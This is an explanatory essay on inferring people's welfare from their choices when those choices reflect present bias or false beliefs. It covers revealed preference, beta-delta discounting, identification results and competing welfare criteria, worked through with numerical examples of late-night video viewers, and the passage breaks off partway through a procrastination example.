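# Inferring User Welfare from Behaviour When Preferences Are Time-Inconsistent or Misinformed

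## What behaviour can and cannot say about a person's interests

Inferring welfare from behaviour means using what people do to work out what is good for them. Economists do this when they judge a policy by what people choose under it. Online platforms do it when they use the videos someone finished as a guide to what to show next. The method works well as long as people know the consequences of their choices and keep to their own plans. But people often stay up later than they meant to or make choices based on false information, and an observer who sees only the choice will assume it reflects what they want.

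The target of the inference is a person's considered interests, meaning what they would want for themselves if they were informed and reflecting, rather than acting on impulse or error. Philosophers have a closely related idea, "ideally considered" preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes as those a person would hold after thorough, calm deliberation with all the relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. According to the entry, there is no easy way to work these out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

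### Utility, belief and revealed preference

Decision theorists usually explain a choice by what the person believes each option will lead to and how much they value those consequences. Utility is a number that represents how much they value them. At its simplest, it only ranks options, so the difference between two utilities has no meaning. To measure how much better one option is than another, theorists use lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday destination prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose they also find Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, this is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's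 utility is also 3/4. In the standard theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The measure uses the person's own probabilities, so a false belief can change their choice even when their values stay the same. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary (Amsterdam at 1, Cardiff at 5 and Bangkok at 4 would represent the same preferences), so a loss of 4 need not be equally bad for two people.

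Nobody can directly observe another person's utilities, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone. Revealed preference, in the looser sense that most applied work needs, is the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. If someone chooses X when Y was also on offer, then X is at least as good for them as Y. Economists can test whether a record of choices is consistent using the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that someone who has chosen X when Y was available never choose Y when X is also available.

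Some economists hold the stricter view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour, as Beck (2024) summarises it in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. The usual reply is that choices also depend on beliefs. A student picks a degree because of what she thinks it will lead to, so with the same values but different beliefs she might have picked another. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists in practice already treat preferences as subjective states that determine choices only in combination with beliefs. The dispute may not matter much for predicting the next choice, but it matters a great deal for welfare, because someone who defines preference as choice cannot describe a choice as going against the chooser's own preferences.

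### Discounting and present bias

Many choices trade something now against something later. In the standard economic model, also from Samuelson, people multiply the value of a future outcome by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. With δ = 0.9 per year, a benefit of 100 counts for 90 if it is a year away and for 81 if it is two years away. A person who discounts this way is impatient but consistent, because delaying two outcomes by another year shrinks their values by the same factor and so doesn't change which one the person prefers.

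People often treat the same delay differently depending on how soon it starts. In a lecture on *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), Laibson asks his audience to choose between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then between a 15-minute massage in a week and a 20-minute massage in a week and an hour. Someone who picks the shorter massage in the first case and the longer one in the second is willing to wait the extra hour only when it is a week away. Economists call this present bias. People with present bias put extra weight on immediate rewards and costs, which makes them abandon earlier plans.

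The β–δ model captures it with one additional number. Write uₜ for the utility that a person experiences in period t. Seen from period t, the whole future is worth

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

where β also lies between 0 and 1. Every future payoff is multiplied by β once, however far away it is, and by δ for each period of delay. With β = 1 the formula is Samuelson's. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the conflict between a single person's present and future selves. One of his illustrations has β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. The weights on today and the three following periods are then 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Nearly all the impatience sits between now and the next period, so a trade-off between two future dates looks very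 different once the earlier date arrives.

A present-biased person's behaviour also depends on whether they foresee the bias. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares two extremes. A naive person wrongly expects to act tomorrow as they would wish today, while a sophisticated person predicts their future behaviour correctly. Only the sophisticated person has a reason to want a commitment device, which is a restriction that people put on their own later choices, such as a savings account that pays out only in December. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

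### Three viewers with the same habit

Petra, Ian and Mina each watch videos late every night. For each of them, the immediate pleasure is worth 6, and the actual harm from tiredness the next day is 10.

Petra is present-biased, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. She knows she will lose 10 the next day, but at midnight she counts that loss at half, so watching is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 to her. Ian has no present bias but is consistently impatient, with β = 1 and δ = 0.5, so watching is also worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 to him. (A δ of 0.5 per day is unrealistically low, since something ten days away would count for about a thousandth of its value, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Mina is perfectly patient, with β = δ = 1, but misinformed. She thinks a late night spoils the next day about half the time, when it always does, so she expects a loss of 5 and values watching at 6 − 5 = +1.

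All three watch, and they would pass the weak axiom because they never choose differently from the same pair of options. We need other observations to tell them apart.

One is a choice made a day ahead. Suppose each viewer makes a binding decision this evening about whether to watch tomorrow night. The pleasure is then one day away and the harm two days away. For Petra, β applies to both because both lie in the future, so watching is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 and she chooses not to watch. Watching is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = +0.5 to Ian and +1 to Mina, who still believes the harm is smaller than it is, so both choose to watch.

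Their reactions to information also distinguish Mina from Petra and Ian. Petra and Ian already know that the true cost is 10, so they keep watching when they are told. Mina recalculates, finds 6 − 10 = −4, and stops.

| Viewer | Watching tonight | Deciding a day ahead | Tonight, knowing the true cost | Undistorted valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra (present-biased) | +1 | −2 | +1 | −4 |
| Ian (consistently impatient) | +1 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |
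| Mina (misinformed) | +1 | +1 | −4 | −4 |

The last column shows what watching is worth to each person without the distortion. Petra's sum uses β = 1, Mina's uses the true cost, and Ian's is unchanged. This approach treats β as an error and δ as a matter of taste, which some philosophers and economists would not accept.

So the same habit serves Ian's interests and damages Petra's and Mina's, and the remedies differ too. A notice about the harm of lost sleep would help Mina but not Petra. A compulsory midnight lock on the app would help both women but harm Ian. A voluntary lock would help Petra only if she is sophisticated, because she would then expect to give in tomorrow and would sacrifice up to 2 units of utility today to prevent it. A naive Petra expects to go to bed on time, so she sees no use for a lock, and Ian and Mina see none either. An observer who looks for present bias only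 among people who ask for locks will therefore miss a naive Petra. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, suggest a bet instead, in which people win a small sum if they correctly predict what they will later choose. The sum must be too small to alter that choice. A naive Petra would lose the bet because she would predict that she will go to bed on time.

### Identification

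Statisticians and economists call a quantity identified if only one value of it fits the data under the model's assumptions. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from a more formal version, in which a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions of the data. Petra, Ian and Mina have different parameters but produce the same nightly record, so their parameters are not identified. A larger sample does not help, because a thousand nights of viewing fit all three descriptions exactly as well as one night does.

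Let v be the pleasure of watching, c the true cost and b the cost the person believes in. Someone watches tonight if v is greater than βδb. If they decide a day ahead, they choose to watch if v is greater than δb, because β then applies to both sides and cancels. A person who watches tonight but declines a day ahead must therefore have βδb < v < δb, which is possible only if β is below 1. The observer can infer this without knowing how much the person enjoys the videos. Similarly, a person who stops after learning the true cost must have βδb < v < βδc, so they must have underestimated the cost.

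These are bounds, not exact values. Even an observer who knew that Petra's pleasure is 6, her cost is 10 and her δ is 1 could conclude only that her β is below 0.6. Econometricians call this set identification (Lewbel, 2018). A bound is enough for some purposes. Petra's choice a day ahead shows that her undistorted valuation is negative, which is all the observer needs to know to conclude that she would be better off asleep.

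Ian's preferences are harder to infer. He watches, plans to watch, and still watches when he knows the cost, but a perfectly patient person whose pleasure was 12 instead of 6 would do the same. Confusing these two people is harmless, because watching is good for both of them on their own terms. It is worse to confuse Ian with someone who has both Petra's present bias and Mina's false belief. Watching tonight is worth 6 − 0.5 × 5 = +3.5 to this person. A day ahead, it is worth 0.5 × (6 − 5) = +0.5. Tonight, with the true cost known, it is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1. This person therefore chooses to watch in all three cases, as Ian does, though the undistorted valuation is −4. They would refuse only if an observer first corrected the belief and then asked a day ahead.

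Each test also depends on assumptions. Petra's reversal reveals present bias only if the pleasure she expects from the videos is the same in the evening as at midnight and she learns nothing in between. Mina's reaction reveals a false belief only if she trusts the message. Behaviour depends on a person's preferences, beliefs and way of deciding, so an observer needs data or assumptions about two of these to infer the third.

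Köszegi and Rabin argue that this holds even for people who never make mistakes, and they illustrate it with a deliberately absurd example. A person's utility could depend on what they could have had as well as on what they get. This person might choose cake over a painful death whenever both are available, yet be happiest if somebody imposed the painful death without offering a choice. No record of choices could refute this, because a choice always comes with alternatives. Everyone rightly rejects the hypothesis, but they do so by assumption. Köszegi and Rabin therefore recommend stating one's assumptions and choosing sensible ones. They are fairly optimistic about this approach, because people's behaviour can reveal preferences they fail to act on, as Petra's does when she decides tonight to turn down tomorrow's videos.

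### Why platforms face the problem at scale

Online platforms decide what to show users mostly on the basis of engagement, which is recorded use such as clicks, viewing time and session length. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe how platforms use these records to estimate what users want, and so make the revealed-preference assumption that people's choices show their preferences. This assumption could mislead platforms even if they all put their users' happiness before revenue, just as a kind host may keep refilling a bowl of crisps that the guests wish were out of reach.

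Predicting a person's behaviour more accurately does not necessarily reveal their interests. Designers of preference-learning systems often allow for human error by adding random noise to an otherwise rational model. Random errors average out over many observations, but present bias and false beliefs push choices in the same direction every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could forecast each cigarette and still miss what the smoker values. Experiments that measure engagement have the same limit. If a platform tests a new design on a random half of its users and they watch for ten minutes longer, the extra minutes may come from users who value the time, users who had wanted to stop, or users who were misinformed about what they were watching.

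## Which of a person's conflicting choices should count

Petra, the present-biased viewer, decides every afternoon to be asleep by eleven and is still watching videos at midnight. An observer could record all her choices and measure her β exactly, and still not know whether the afternoon choice or the midnight one should count. The same problem arises when someone would choose differently if they knew more. To settle such cases, the observer needs a welfare criterion, a rule for deciding which choices, judgements or experiences count as evidence of what is good for a person.

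### Why more data do not supply the criterion

It is tempting to think that better measurement, perhaps of the brain, would reveal which choice is the genuine one. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that it cannot. Zhu uses a model in which a person acts on a mixture of two utilities:

λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility

The person acts on a weighted mixture of long-run and short-run utility. The weight on long-run utility, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the person encounters a cue, such as a cigarette packet. The mixture determines what the person does, what they learn and, through learning, the brain signals that a scanner might pick up. To score a policy, an evaluator must choose which utility to add up over time. This choice doesn't affect the person's behaviour or brain, so the data fit equally well whichever utility the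 evaluator picks. For example, hiding cigarette packets behind a shutter would raise welfare as measured by long-run utility but could lower it as measured by short-run utility.

The result follows almost directly from Zhu's definition of the criterion as something that plays no part in producing the data. But that definition fairly describes how economists use welfare criteria, and the point would hold however much scanners improved.

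The observer is often also unsure which model of behaviour is correct. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, smokers foresee that each cigarette will strengthen later cravings and smoke anyway, because on balance they prefer to. In a rival theory, cues trigger cigarettes that the smoker would rather not have. According to Zhu, both theories predict the same uptake of smoking among adolescents, response to price rises announced in advance and stated wish to stop. Yet smoking is a mistake for many people in the second theory and for nobody in the first. Brain measurements could tell the theories apart if the theories implied different signals for the same choices, though Zhu does not think that existing studies of adolescents are good enough for this. Even a clear answer would identify only the mechanism, and someone would still have to argue that the long-run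 utility is the one that matters.

Governments decide which of a person's conflicting choices should count, whether or not they discuss it. For the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts sales by the buyer's date of birth, the health department measured the benefits by health outcomes rather than by smokers' own choices, and valued a year of life in good health at £70,000.

### Counting every choice

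One response is to respect all of a person's choices and draw conclusions only where they agree. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) turns this into a formal rule. It separates the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect behaviour but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to welfare. Examples are the time of the choice, the default, and a number someone happened to mention beforehand. Option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y (x P* y) if, in the situations that count, the person never chooses y when x is available. For someone whose choices are consistent, this is ordinary revealed preference.

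If a person picks A over B in advance but B over A on the spot, neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other, because each was chosen when the other was available. P* therefore does not rank them.

Bernheim and Rangel reject the idea of avoiding the conflict by treating "A chosen on Monday" and "A chosen on Tuesday" as different options. On that approach, a planner deciding on the person's behalf would be choosing between "A chosen by the planner" and "B chosen by the planner", and the person has never faced either option. Anyone who wants guidance from the person's choices has to treat A as the same option no matter who chooses it or when.

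The rule has two attractive properties. First, its rankings never form a cycle. Suppose A P* B, B P* C and C P* A, and offer the person all three. Whichever option they pick, P* ranks another available option above it, which implies that they would never pick it from this menu, a contradiction. Second, the rule never overrules a choice, meaning that it never ranks another option on the menu above one that the person was willing to pick from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this second property ranks fewer pairs of options than P* does. If P* does not rank A above B, the person was willing to pick B from some menu that included A, so any rule that ranks A above B overrules that choice.

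How much this leaves unranked depends on the behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel derive a test for the β–δ model, assuming that people correctly foresee their later choices and that every way of arranging those choices over time counts. To compare two plans, the test values the second with the ordinary β–δ formula and the first more harshly, so that a payoff k periods away counts for (βδ)ᵏ of its size. The first plan is unambiguously chosen over the second only if it still comes out ahead. The harsher discount is needed because the person might face the decision step by step, with a slightly earlier and slightly smaller reward on offer at every step, and give in each time.

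The effect is drastic when the periods are short. If β is 0.95 per day and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, a person making a single choice between a reward today and a later one will wait for anything worth about 5 per cent more. But P* ranks the later reward higher only if it is worth about 4.7 times as much when it is 30 days away, and more than a hundred million times as much when it is a year away. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with such values their criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving.

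To rank A and B, an evaluator has to exclude some choices. A ranks above B if the evaluator excludes on-the-spot choices, and below B if the evaluator excludes advance choices. Bernheim and Rangel give a reason for each exclusion. When a person chooses in advance, away from the temptation, the processes that cause lapses of self-control do not start. But people may properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them, and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns cannot resolve this disagreement.

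### Leaving out choices that rest on a misunderstanding

The obvious rule for excluding choices is circular because it defines a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and true preferences as the ones revealed by choices that aren't mistaken. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, avoid this by counting a choice as a mistake only if it meets two conditions. The person must choose differently in some other situation where the menu or presentation is different. The original choice must also rest on a view of the options that conflicts with the information the person had, which Bernheim and Taubinsky call characterization failure. For example, a borrower meets both conditions if they read a monthly interest rate as an annual one and would refuse the loan if the lender quoted the annual rate, and we can establish this without knowing their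 true preferences.

The justification depends on a distinction between direct and indirect judgements. Direct judgements concern things people care about for their own sake, such as comfort or the company of friends, and indirect judgements concern the means to those things. Bernheim and Taubinsky argue that psychologists have given good reasons to distrust some indirect judgements, because people misread evidence and miscalculate, but no good reasons to distrust direct ones. Each person's life is their own, and nobody else has access to how it feels from inside. An evaluator who rejects someone's direct judgement simply has a different idea of a good life.

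As worded, the definition covers people who misread the information in front of them, but it does not clearly cover someone who reasonably believes something false because nobody has told them otherwise.

It also does little about present bias. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a decision as an attempt to choose the available action whose consequences score highest on the person's objective. A critic can say that the person misunderstood which actions were available, misunderstood their consequences, failed to pick the highest-scoring one, or had the wrong objective. The first two are characterization failures. Bernheim and Taubinsky do not accept the last as grounds for calling a choice mistaken, because it challenges a direct judgement. Weakness of will is a failure to pick the highest-scoring action only if the viewer has the same objective at midnight as in the afternoon. If her objective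 at midnight is different, the critic is objecting to what she wants. She knows that she will be tired tomorrow, so there is no misunderstanding to correct. A naive viewer's refusal of a lock on the app might be excluded, because it rests on a false prediction of her own behaviour, but her decision to keep watching would still count.

The choices that remain after the exclusions may therefore give only a range of values. In one of Bernheim and Taubinsky's examples, a man called Norman has two football tickets, and the lowest price he would accept for them varies between $50 and $60 depending on how the question is asked. If neither version misleads him, his answers show only that keeping and using the tickets benefits him by $50 to $60. That is precise enough for many decisions, but the viewer's range runs from a gain to a loss.

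### The long-run criterion

Most economists who use the β–δ model want a definite answer, and many get one by setting β to 1 and keeping δ, which is called the long-run criterion. O'Donoghue and Rabin motivate it in *Doing It Now or Later* by imagining a period before the first decision, when the person has nothing to choose and looks ahead at everything that will happen. Every payoff is then in the future, so β scales them all equally and doesn't affect which outcome the person prefers.

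The rationale is that β represents a preference for whichever moment is the present. On Monday the viewer wants to sleep on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday nights. On Tuesday night she makes an exception for Tuesday but still wants to sleep on the other two. Her preference about any given night stays the same until that night arrives, and changes only when the pleasure of watching is immediate.

Even that self will sometimes accept a general rule. At midnight Petra expects to lose 1 unit by giving up tonight's videos and to gain 2 by giving up tomorrow's, so she would agree to a lock that started immediately, as long as it also covered tomorrow. This gives some support to the long-run criterion but doesn't prove it, because she would prefer a lock that started tomorrow.

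Critics object that the criterion simply sides with the self who makes the plans. The earlier selves are more numerous, but they give up nothing by favouring an early night, so it isn't obvious why they should prevail. O'Donoghue and Rabin's first period is also imaginary, so no one ever chooses from it. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that a person may embrace the objective they act on when consequences are immediate, and that this could even be their true objective. Someone who sets β to 1 assumes otherwise, and a precise estimate of β doesn't support that assumption.

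*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes a person who reverses choices as a present-biased person does, yet has no conflict between selves. This person's patience varies from period to period. Their discount factor is 0.4 with probability 3/4 and 0.9 with probability 1/4, and they learn it only when the period arrives. They can have 50 units of utility now or 100 in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.4, which occurs three times in four, the later reward is worth 40, so they take the 50. When they make the same choice in advance, they do not yet know how patient they will be, so they use the average discount factor, 3/4 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.525. The later reward is then worth more than the earlier one, 52.5 compared with 50, so they always choose to wait.

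Chatterjee and Garrett also consider someone who expects this mixture but draws 0.4 every time. In one-off choices between present and future rewards, this person behaves exactly like someone in the β–δ model with δ = 0.525 and β = 0.4/0.525, or about 0.76. Under the long-run criterion, waiting is worth 52.5, so taking the 50 is a mistake. Chatterjee and Garrett instead judge by the patience the person actually has when choosing. By that standard, waiting is worth 40, so taking the 50 is correct, and the person's only error is expecting to be more patient than they will be.

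The disagreement also affects policy. Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi, using the long-run criterion, found in 2010 that present-biased people in competitive credit markets borrow too much and repay too late. Chatterjee and Garrett's model produces similar contracts, with penalties for people who take their money early, but they find that people often consume too late, and they attribute the conflict to the different welfare benchmark. When borrowers correctly predict their own patience, a regulator who faces the same constraints as the lenders cannot make them better off.

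Further evidence would help to choose between the two descriptions. If the person correctly expects their patience to vary, keeping the choice open is worth 3/4 × 50 + 1/4 × 90 = 60, which is more than the 52.5 they would get by committing to wait. They would turn down a commitment device that a sophisticated present-biased person would pay for. But a naive present-biased person would turn it down too, so we can't tell from a refusal which description is right. Chatterjee and Garrett's paper is a first draft and contains no data on how much people's patience fluctuates. It does establish that a reversal between advance and on-the-spot choices is not enough to show that the on-the-spot choice is mistaken.

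### What an informed self would want

Philosophers have more often appealed to ideally considered preferences. John Harsanyi, an economist who also wrote on ethics, gave a well-known version in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977). He contrasted the "manifest" preferences people show in their behaviour with the "true" preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The first two conditions deal with false beliefs, and the third is meant to deal with impulse.

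Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated, that milk would be hard to digest and that clear fluids would make him better. Railton asks what a fully informed version of the traveller would want the actual traveller to want, and the answer is clear fluids. He asks this rather than what the informed version would want for himself, because those wants can be a poor guide to what is good for the traveller. For example, someone who already knew everything would have no use for the doctor's advice that the traveller needs.

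Anyone using these accounts must decide whether facts affect a person's welfare directly or only through experience. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine that the government raises Norman's taxes by $100 to help families made homeless by a flood. He would gladly have given the money, but he never hears about the flood and assumes that the government wasted the $100. The policy makes him better off if his informed preferences determine his welfare, but worse off if only his experience matters, because all he feels is annoyance. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest using Norman's own preferences to settle the question, by asking whether he would want such needs met even when he remains unaware of them.

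David Sobel raised a deeper difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare the lives open to them, fully informed people would have to know what each life is like from the inside, and Sobel doubts that one person could know all this at once. For some Amish people, being unaware of the alternatives is part of what their life is like, and someone who has already tried those alternatives cannot have that experience. If the informed person tries the lives one after another, each affects how they experience the next, and their judgement may depend on the order. It may not help if they forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, because different lives bring different standards for judging a life. Nothing guarantees that the recovered memories would combine into a single point of view.

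Sobel's objection is strongest for choices that change who a person becomes, such as a career or a religion. It is weaker for the traveller, who needs only a few facts about digestion, or for someone deciding whether to watch another video. But a defender who requires only "the relevant facts" must say which facts are relevant. The condition about state of mind is similarly incomplete. Harsanyi would presumably disqualify a midnight craving, but he must first have decided that a calm person judges pleasure better than an excited one.

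### Models of error and the inner rational agent

Observers rarely see the choices a person would make if informed and careful, so economists who want to know someone's true preferences usually infer them using a model of how people make mistakes. If they know how preferences lead to choices, including mistaken ones, they can work backwards from the choices to the preferences. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti defended this approach in *Welfare Economics and Bounded Rationality* (2014) against methods that use choices without a theory of how people make them.

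Limited attention illustrates the case for a model. Suppose someone looks only at the first three films in a list, where a certain thriller always appears, and never scrolls down to a documentary she would have enjoyed more. She always picks the thriller when both are available, so the thriller is unambiguously chosen over the documentary. An economist with a model of attention would conclude only that she prefers the thriller to the other two films she saw. A follower of Bernheim and Rangel can reply that the data are incomplete and that moving the documentary to the top would reveal the conflict, but knowing to run that experiment requires a theory of attention.

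The approach depends on having the right model, and several models usually fit the data. It also requires the economist to find a single consistent set of preferences, even where there may be none. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which the day's weather influenced decisions that had no immediate consequences. To recover one true preference, an economist would have to declare that either rain or sunshine distorts people's judgement, with no objective grounds for saying which. Bernheim and Taubinsky add that if Norman would not order a salad under any imaginable circumstances, an economist has no factual basis for claiming that he really prefers salad.

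In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued against trying to find a person's true preferences by removing the errors from their choices. They argued that behavioural economists who do this implicitly picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes the errors, and that psychologists have given no reason to believe in such an agent. Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with the customer's feelings but no limits of attention, memory or self-control. The SuperReasoner might still feel more like eating cake when it is at the front. That would involve no false belief or faulty reasoning, so there would be no error to remove, and no preference between cake and fruit that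 holds for every arrangement of the counter.

Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct preferences for error without believing in an inner agent. On his view, preferences matter to welfare economists because they are evidence of what benefits people, and removing known sources of error improves that evidence. An economist can correct for a smoker's false belief about lung cancer without claiming to know how a perfectly rational smoker would rank everything else.

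Hausman's defence works well when someone can identify a specific error. It is weaker for the choice between cake and fruit, where no one can identify an error. The midnight viewer falls somewhere between these cases. Anyone who treats her β as an error has to explain what she gets wrong at midnight, given that she knows exactly how tired she will be.

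## Inferring preferences from present-biased choices

An observer who treats β as an error still has to measure it before correcting for it. Petra and Ian make the same choice at midnight, and the observer could tell that Petra is worse off for it only by estimating their β, their δ and their enjoyment of the videos. Most records contain only what people did and when. These records reveal little about β, so economists have designed experiments that collect other kinds of choices.

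### Ordinary choice records

Economists usually analyse such records with dynamic discrete choice models. In each period, a person is in some situation, such as good or bad health, and picks one of a few options. Their choice affects the odds of each situation they might face next. They weigh an option's immediate value, its discounted future consequences, and random influences that they can see but the observer can't. The observer assumes that people know the true odds, then looks for utilities and discount factors that reproduce how often people choose each option.

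Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed what an observer must assume, beyond the choice data, to infer utilities. If the observer fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the utility of one reference option now and later, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data. With a different discount factor, a different set fits equally well.

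Suppose a viewer watches late on 60 per cent of nights. In the most common version of the model, the net value of watching equals the log odds of watching, which here is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Even if the observer knows that watching lowers the viewer's welfare by 2 the next day, the 60 per cent figure is consistent with different values for tonight's pleasure: 0.4 if the viewer ignores tomorrow completely, 1.4 with a discount factor of 0.5, and 2.4 with a discount factor of 1. The observer could solve for the discount factor if the pleasure were known, but the pleasure is what the observer is trying to infer.

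Adding present bias makes this worse, because there are now two discount factors to choose freely. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that for sophisticated people any β and δ fit the choices, each pair with its own utilities. (Computer scientists who infer an agent's rewards from its actions, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, run into similar ambiguities.)

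Economists have nevertheless estimated β from ordinary records by assuming particular mathematical forms for utility and for the random influences. *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010) reviews several of these estimates. One study of single mothers' decisions about work and welfare benefits put β at 0.338 and δ at 0.88 per year. Another used American households' retirement savings and credit card debts to estimate an annual discount rate of 48.5 per cent in the short term and 4.3 per cent in the long term, which corresponds to a β of about 0.7. A third studied how long unemployed people searched for work and what wages they accepted, and its results changed with the assumed distribution of wage offers. β may differ between these groups, but the assumptions may also explain part of the spread.

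### People who differ only in what lies ahead

A less arbitrary approach is to look for something that affects what people can expect later but not what their options are worth now. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. If two people differ only in this respect and choose differently, the difference must come from the weight they give to the future.

Fang and Wang applied the idea to mammography, which is unpleasant at the time and may prevent an early death. One of their variables was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after age 70. They assumed that this affects a woman's future health but not how unpleasant she finds the screening. The assumption is questionable because a woman whose mother died young may find the screening itself more frightening.

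Suppose the assumption holds and the future benefit of screening is 2 units greater for one group of women than for another. If 77 per cent of the first group attend and 50 per cent of the second, the log odds of attending differ by 1.2, so the women give the future a weight of 1.2/2 = 0.6. That weight is the product βδ, so it could belong to someone with β = 0.6 and δ = 1, like a milder Petra, or to someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.6, like a milder Ian.

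Separating β from δ takes at least three periods. A payoff one period away has weight βδ and a payoff two periods away has weight βδ², so dividing the second weight by the first gives δ. Abbring and colleagues show that this method works in a three-period example with two exclusion restrictions, as long as people are sophisticated. In longer problems, two restrictions usually leave a finite set of possible values for the pair (β, δ). Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses how sophisticated people's choices change over time to identify β, δ and utility uniquely when they face a fixed end date.

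These results assume that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. In simulations with limited data, Abbring and colleagues could estimate βδ precisely but could estimate β and δ separately only poorly, because the two parameters are almost interchangeable in the equations. This may not matter much when periods are days, since δ must then be close to 1, so βδ is nearly β. It matters more for decisions like mammography, whose effects Fang and Wang follow over two years.

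Fang and Wang also wanted to measure naivety, which depends on β̂, the β that a person expects to have in future. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive one has β̂ = 1, and a partly naive one has a β̂ in between. In their 2010 working paper, Fang and Wang estimated β at about 0.72 and β̂ at about 0.99, so the women were present-biased and almost entirely unaware of it. In the published 2015 version, they claimed that with enough exclusion restrictions, "almost all" data sets that the model can generate identify β, β̂, δ and the utilities together.

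Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that Fang and Wang's proof fails. The proof relies on a theorem about systems with more equations than unknowns. Almost no imaginable data set satisfies all the equations in such a system. The theorem covers almost all imaginable data sets, but the exceptions include every data set that the model could have produced, so it does not apply to the data that Fang and Wang cared about.

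Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that the unknowns can be determined. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, three measurements each equal the sum of the same two unknown numbers. If all three measurements are 5, the unknowns could be 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or any other pair that sums to 5.

The values 0.72 and 0.99 may be right, but nobody has proved that other values would not fit the mammography data equally well. Abbring and Daljord described the partly naive case as an open question, although Abbring and colleagues mention one solution for a three-period model with special restrictions.

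### Leaving things to the last minute

Procrastination looks like a more direct sign of present bias. If many people pay their parking fines on the final day, they may have kept putting off an unpleasant task. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, studied what an observer could learn from such timing alone.

In Heidhues and Strack's model, a person has to complete a task by a deadline or incur a penalty. Each day they find out how pleasant or unpleasant the task would be that day, and decide whether to do it or wait. The daily payoffs come from a single distribution that the person knows and the observer does not. Heidhues and Strack make the observer's problem easier by assuming that nobody forgets about the task and that the observer knows the exact probability, for each day, that someone who has not yet done the task will do it.

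Even people without present bias have a reason to wait, because tomorrow may be more convenient. This reason weakens as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that the probability of doing the task therefore never falls from one day to the next, whatever the person's β, β̂ and δ. Everyone in the model would rush at the end, whether or not they are present-biased.

An example with two people facing a two-day deadline shows how completely the timing can hide β. For both, each day is easy with probability 1/4, ordinary with probability 1/4 and bad with probability 1/2. The penalty is 10, incurred the day after the deadline, and δ is 1.

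| | Cost on an easy day | Cost on an ordinary day | Cost on a bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (β = 1) | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Ben (β = 0.5) | 1 | 4 | 12 |

On the last day, Anna does the task if it costs less than the penalty of 10, so she does it unless the day is bad. On the first day, she expects waiting to cost 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 8 + 1/2 × 10 = 7.5. She therefore does the task if the day is easy and waits if it is ordinary or bad.

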